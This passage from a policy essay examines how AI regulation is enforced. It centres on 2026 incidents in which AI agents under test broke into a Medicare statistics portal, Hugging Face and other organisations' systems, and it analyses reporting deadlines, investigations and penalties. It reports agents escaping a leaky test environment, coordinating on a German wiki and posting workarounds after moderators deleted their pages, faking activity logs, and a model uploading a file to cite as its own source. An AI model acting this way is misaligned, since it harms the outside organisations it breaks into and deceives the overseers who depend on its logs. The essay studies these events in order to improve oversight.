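3. They use more intrusive methods, such as tests that release more information. More people may read the company's code, starting with its own employees and ending, if necessary, with the inspectors.
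4. In an emergency, they demand that the company switch off some or all of its computing clusters while they investigate.
5. The authorities impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, so that nobody can build up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones.

Inspectors can save a lot of money by asking a company to explain a flag before they investigate it. Suppose there are 101 flags, of which 100 are false alarms and one is a real violation. If asking for clarification costs $1,000 per flag and resolves 95 of the false alarms, six cases remain. Investigating those at $50,000 each brings the total to about $400,000, compared with about $5 million for investigating every flag. But a guilty company may also have a convincing explanation ready, so inspectors should fully investigate some of the cases where they accept the explanation.

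Asking first also makes a pause more practical. If a forbidden job has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a one in six chance that a job is forbidden means an expected harm of about $1.7 billion. Switching off a site with 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million, so the pause is worthwhile if it can still prevent the harm. The same reasoning would justify a week's pause for a single unexamined flag, but pausing for a week after each of 101 flags a year would keep the site off all year.

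Partial penalties are harder to defend. If inspectors are 60 per cent sure in each case and every suspected company pays 60 per cent of the fine, four in ten of those that pay are innocent. Extra inspections at the company's expense would be fairer, because the authorities could stop them once the company is cleared.

A company might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the rules could make refusal itself a violation. The penalty for refusing has to be about as large as the penalty for the suspected violation, or guilty companies will refuse. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act does this, at least on paper, by setting the same maximum fine for ignoring a request for information, or answering it misleadingly, as for the underlying violation. Innocent companies may also refuse,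 to protect trade secrets, so the presumption is fairer if inspectors can check the evidence without seeing the secrets.

### The Medicare breach

In 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody has proved that a company deliberately violated a rule in any of these incidents. The incidents are still a test of the reporting system, because somebody had to notice what the agents had done, decide whether to tell anyone, and alert people who could respond.

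On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and turned to the portal because it had failed to get non-public data from a government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

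- **By 12 August**, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of past agent runs.
- **On 10 September**, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **On 11 September**, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- **On 15 September**, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
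- **On 19 September**, the news reached the prime minister's office.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. The portal held aggregate statistics, not individual medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Albanese was angry about how long OpenAI took to report the breach after discovering it, but he also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

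OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, 54 before its security team recorded it and 29 after. If a violation were deliberate, the second delay would probably be longer, since a company that wanted to hide it wouldn't notify the government at all. The first might be shorter, because the people responsible would know about the violation immediately and one of them could report it.

### Other incidents and the rules that missed them

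The table compares the Medicare breach with other incidents that became public in 2026.

| Incident | Who found or reported it | When it became public | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected it | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI on 21 July | California said it fell below SB 53's threshold |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki, spring | Outside researchers exposed it, though OpenAI reportedly knew | September, at least three months later | Outside SB 53, with no clear category in the EU code |
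| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | 24 September, 97 days later | Apparently none |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic reported it | July, days after OpenAI's disclosure | Outside SB 53 |
| Meta's agents enter outside systems | Meta reported it | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Outside SB 53 |

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. WSHU's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May and later admitted in a technical report that it had missed several warning signs.

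OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to communicate with one another. When moderators began deleting their pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which researchers took as a sign that employees had found out. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in its research.

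Anthropic's incidents began when Irregular, an outside firm testing its models, accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude then got into real systems by exploiting weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. OpenAI has described a similar incident at Irregular involving one of its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta came forward days after OpenAI. This suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others, although Anthropic and Meta may have been planning to disclose anyway.

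In September OpenAI published six more cases, which it had discovered between 25 May and 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Most were less serious, such as a model that uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. In October OpenAI disclosed four more. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

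The Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's harm-based definitions of a reportable incident because it caused neither physical injury nor catastrophic harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that the law's separate category for deceptive models arguably doesn't apply either. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to provoke this, but the category also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a company could dispute. New York and Illinois use identical definitions.

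On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which seems relevant to whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events because the law requires a company to know how dangerous an incident was before it has to file the report that would help others find out.

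Even the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, could study only 18 days of activity, and they agreed at OpenAI's request not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Iklé thought the evidence of a violation had to seem authoritative and impartial to the public. The researchers may well have been impartial, but the public might doubt it because the company they were investigating had limited what they could assess.

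### Deadlines that start at discovery

When an incident does qualify, California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. From January 2027, Illinois will allow 72 hours, or 24 hours for the most urgent cases. The table applies these limits to the Medicare breach as if it had qualified, assuming that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August and that each deadline starts at discovery.

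| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | 10 September | 83 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| 24 hours | 13 August | 55 |

The strictest deadline would have cut the delay by about a third. It could not have shortened the first 54 days, because it would not yet have started. A shorter deadline is still useful, particularly if other portals have the same vulnerability, but better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government could have saved more time.

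A report filed in California also goes to the state's emergency office rather than to the victim, so it might not have warned anyone in Canberra. Some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use of their models. Arnold and Llerena criticise these restrictions and want more sharing with federal agencies and allied governments. Judging by the Medicare email, a simpler precaution would be for each government to give developers an address that somebody monitors day and night.

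OpenAI now supports a broader law and has asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If developers also had to report such incidents, the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would probably qualify. The wiki incident might not, since the agents mainly used the wiki to post messages. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

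### Investigations by the states

State attorneys general were able to begin asking questions without a reporting law. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, demanding that it preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August, and Connecticut joined a multistate investigation in September.

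Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless the company accepts outside oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of endangering the public and obstructing the state's investigation. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the lawsuit alleges that the company withheld the full list of incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

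These are allegations, and a court may decide that OpenAI gave the state everything it was required to. But if they are correct, California was still asking for clarification four months after the attack. If the rules treated an inadequate answer as a violation, companies would have less to gain by delaying.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August 2026. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it received their latest replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the replies.

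The companies may argue that the act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Some exemption makes sense, because a developer can't find out whether a model can hack without letting it try, and the rules for products on the market may not suit an experiment in a sealed environment. However, models are likely to have the fewest safeguards during tests, and the environment at Irregular turned out not to be sealed.

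A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offers a compromise. The rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would be easy to explain to a judge, but the Commission could act only after an escape. If one careless test in 50 led to an escape, the other 49 would remain exempt even though the companies took the same risk.

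Article 55 of the act may support a stricter reading. It requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to do so. On that reading, a company could break the law by running a badly isolated test even if nothing escaped. This is much better suited to preventing irreversible harm, but a court would have to decide how far the duty extends to unreleased models.

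The Commission also faces the political pressure that Iklé had in mind. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so fining one could lead to a wider dispute. The Commission might decide that a fine was not worth the dispute, and a developer that expected this would have less to fear from detection.

### Penalties that discourage disclosure

Punishing companies for the incidents they disclose may lead them to disclose less. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million in legal fees, lost customers and extra scrutiny, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it anyway. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless getting caught would cost more than $500 million, which is far above SB 53's maximum fine for failing to report. Arnold and Llerena similarly note that voluntary reporting brings more scrutiny to companies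 that offer information than to those that don't.

The Australian government had failed to notice the Medicare breach for 83 days, so OpenAI could perhaps have kept quiet without anyone finding out. Sending the email counts in its favour, even though the email was late and went to the wrong place. In September OpenAI also adopted a framework under which any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, although technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

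Offering a lower fine to companies that report themselves would encourage disclosure, but too low a fine would encourage violations. The company in the earlier example, which would gain €100 million by skipping a required test, would report itself for any fine below the €180 million it would pay on average if it didn't. But if the reduced fine were only €50 million, the company could skip the test, report itself and still gain €50 million. To deter the violation, the reduced fine must also be more than €100 million. If the chance of being fined fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the average fine would be €90 million, and no reduced fine could both deter the violation and make reporting worthwhile.

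Leniency is easier to justify for accidents, because the company gained little from them beyond what it saved on precautions. American aviation has treated accidental and deliberate violations differently since the 1970s. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but deliberate violations and crimes do not qualify. An AI developer would have a strong reason to describe a deliberate violation as an accident, so investigators would need its logs and access to its staff before granting leniency.

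Regulators could also fine companies for reporting an incident late instead of for the incident itself. With a fine of $10 million for each day past a 15-day deadline, reporting the Medicare breach 29 days after discovery would have cost OpenAI $140 million. But if the 15 days start at discovery, a company can avoid the fine by not looking, and OpenAI found this breach only because it went back through old runs. The law would need to require a minimum level of monitoring and count the 15 days from when that monitoring should have raised an alarm. To keep investigations from delaying the first report, companies could send a short notice first and the details once they have dealt with the incident.
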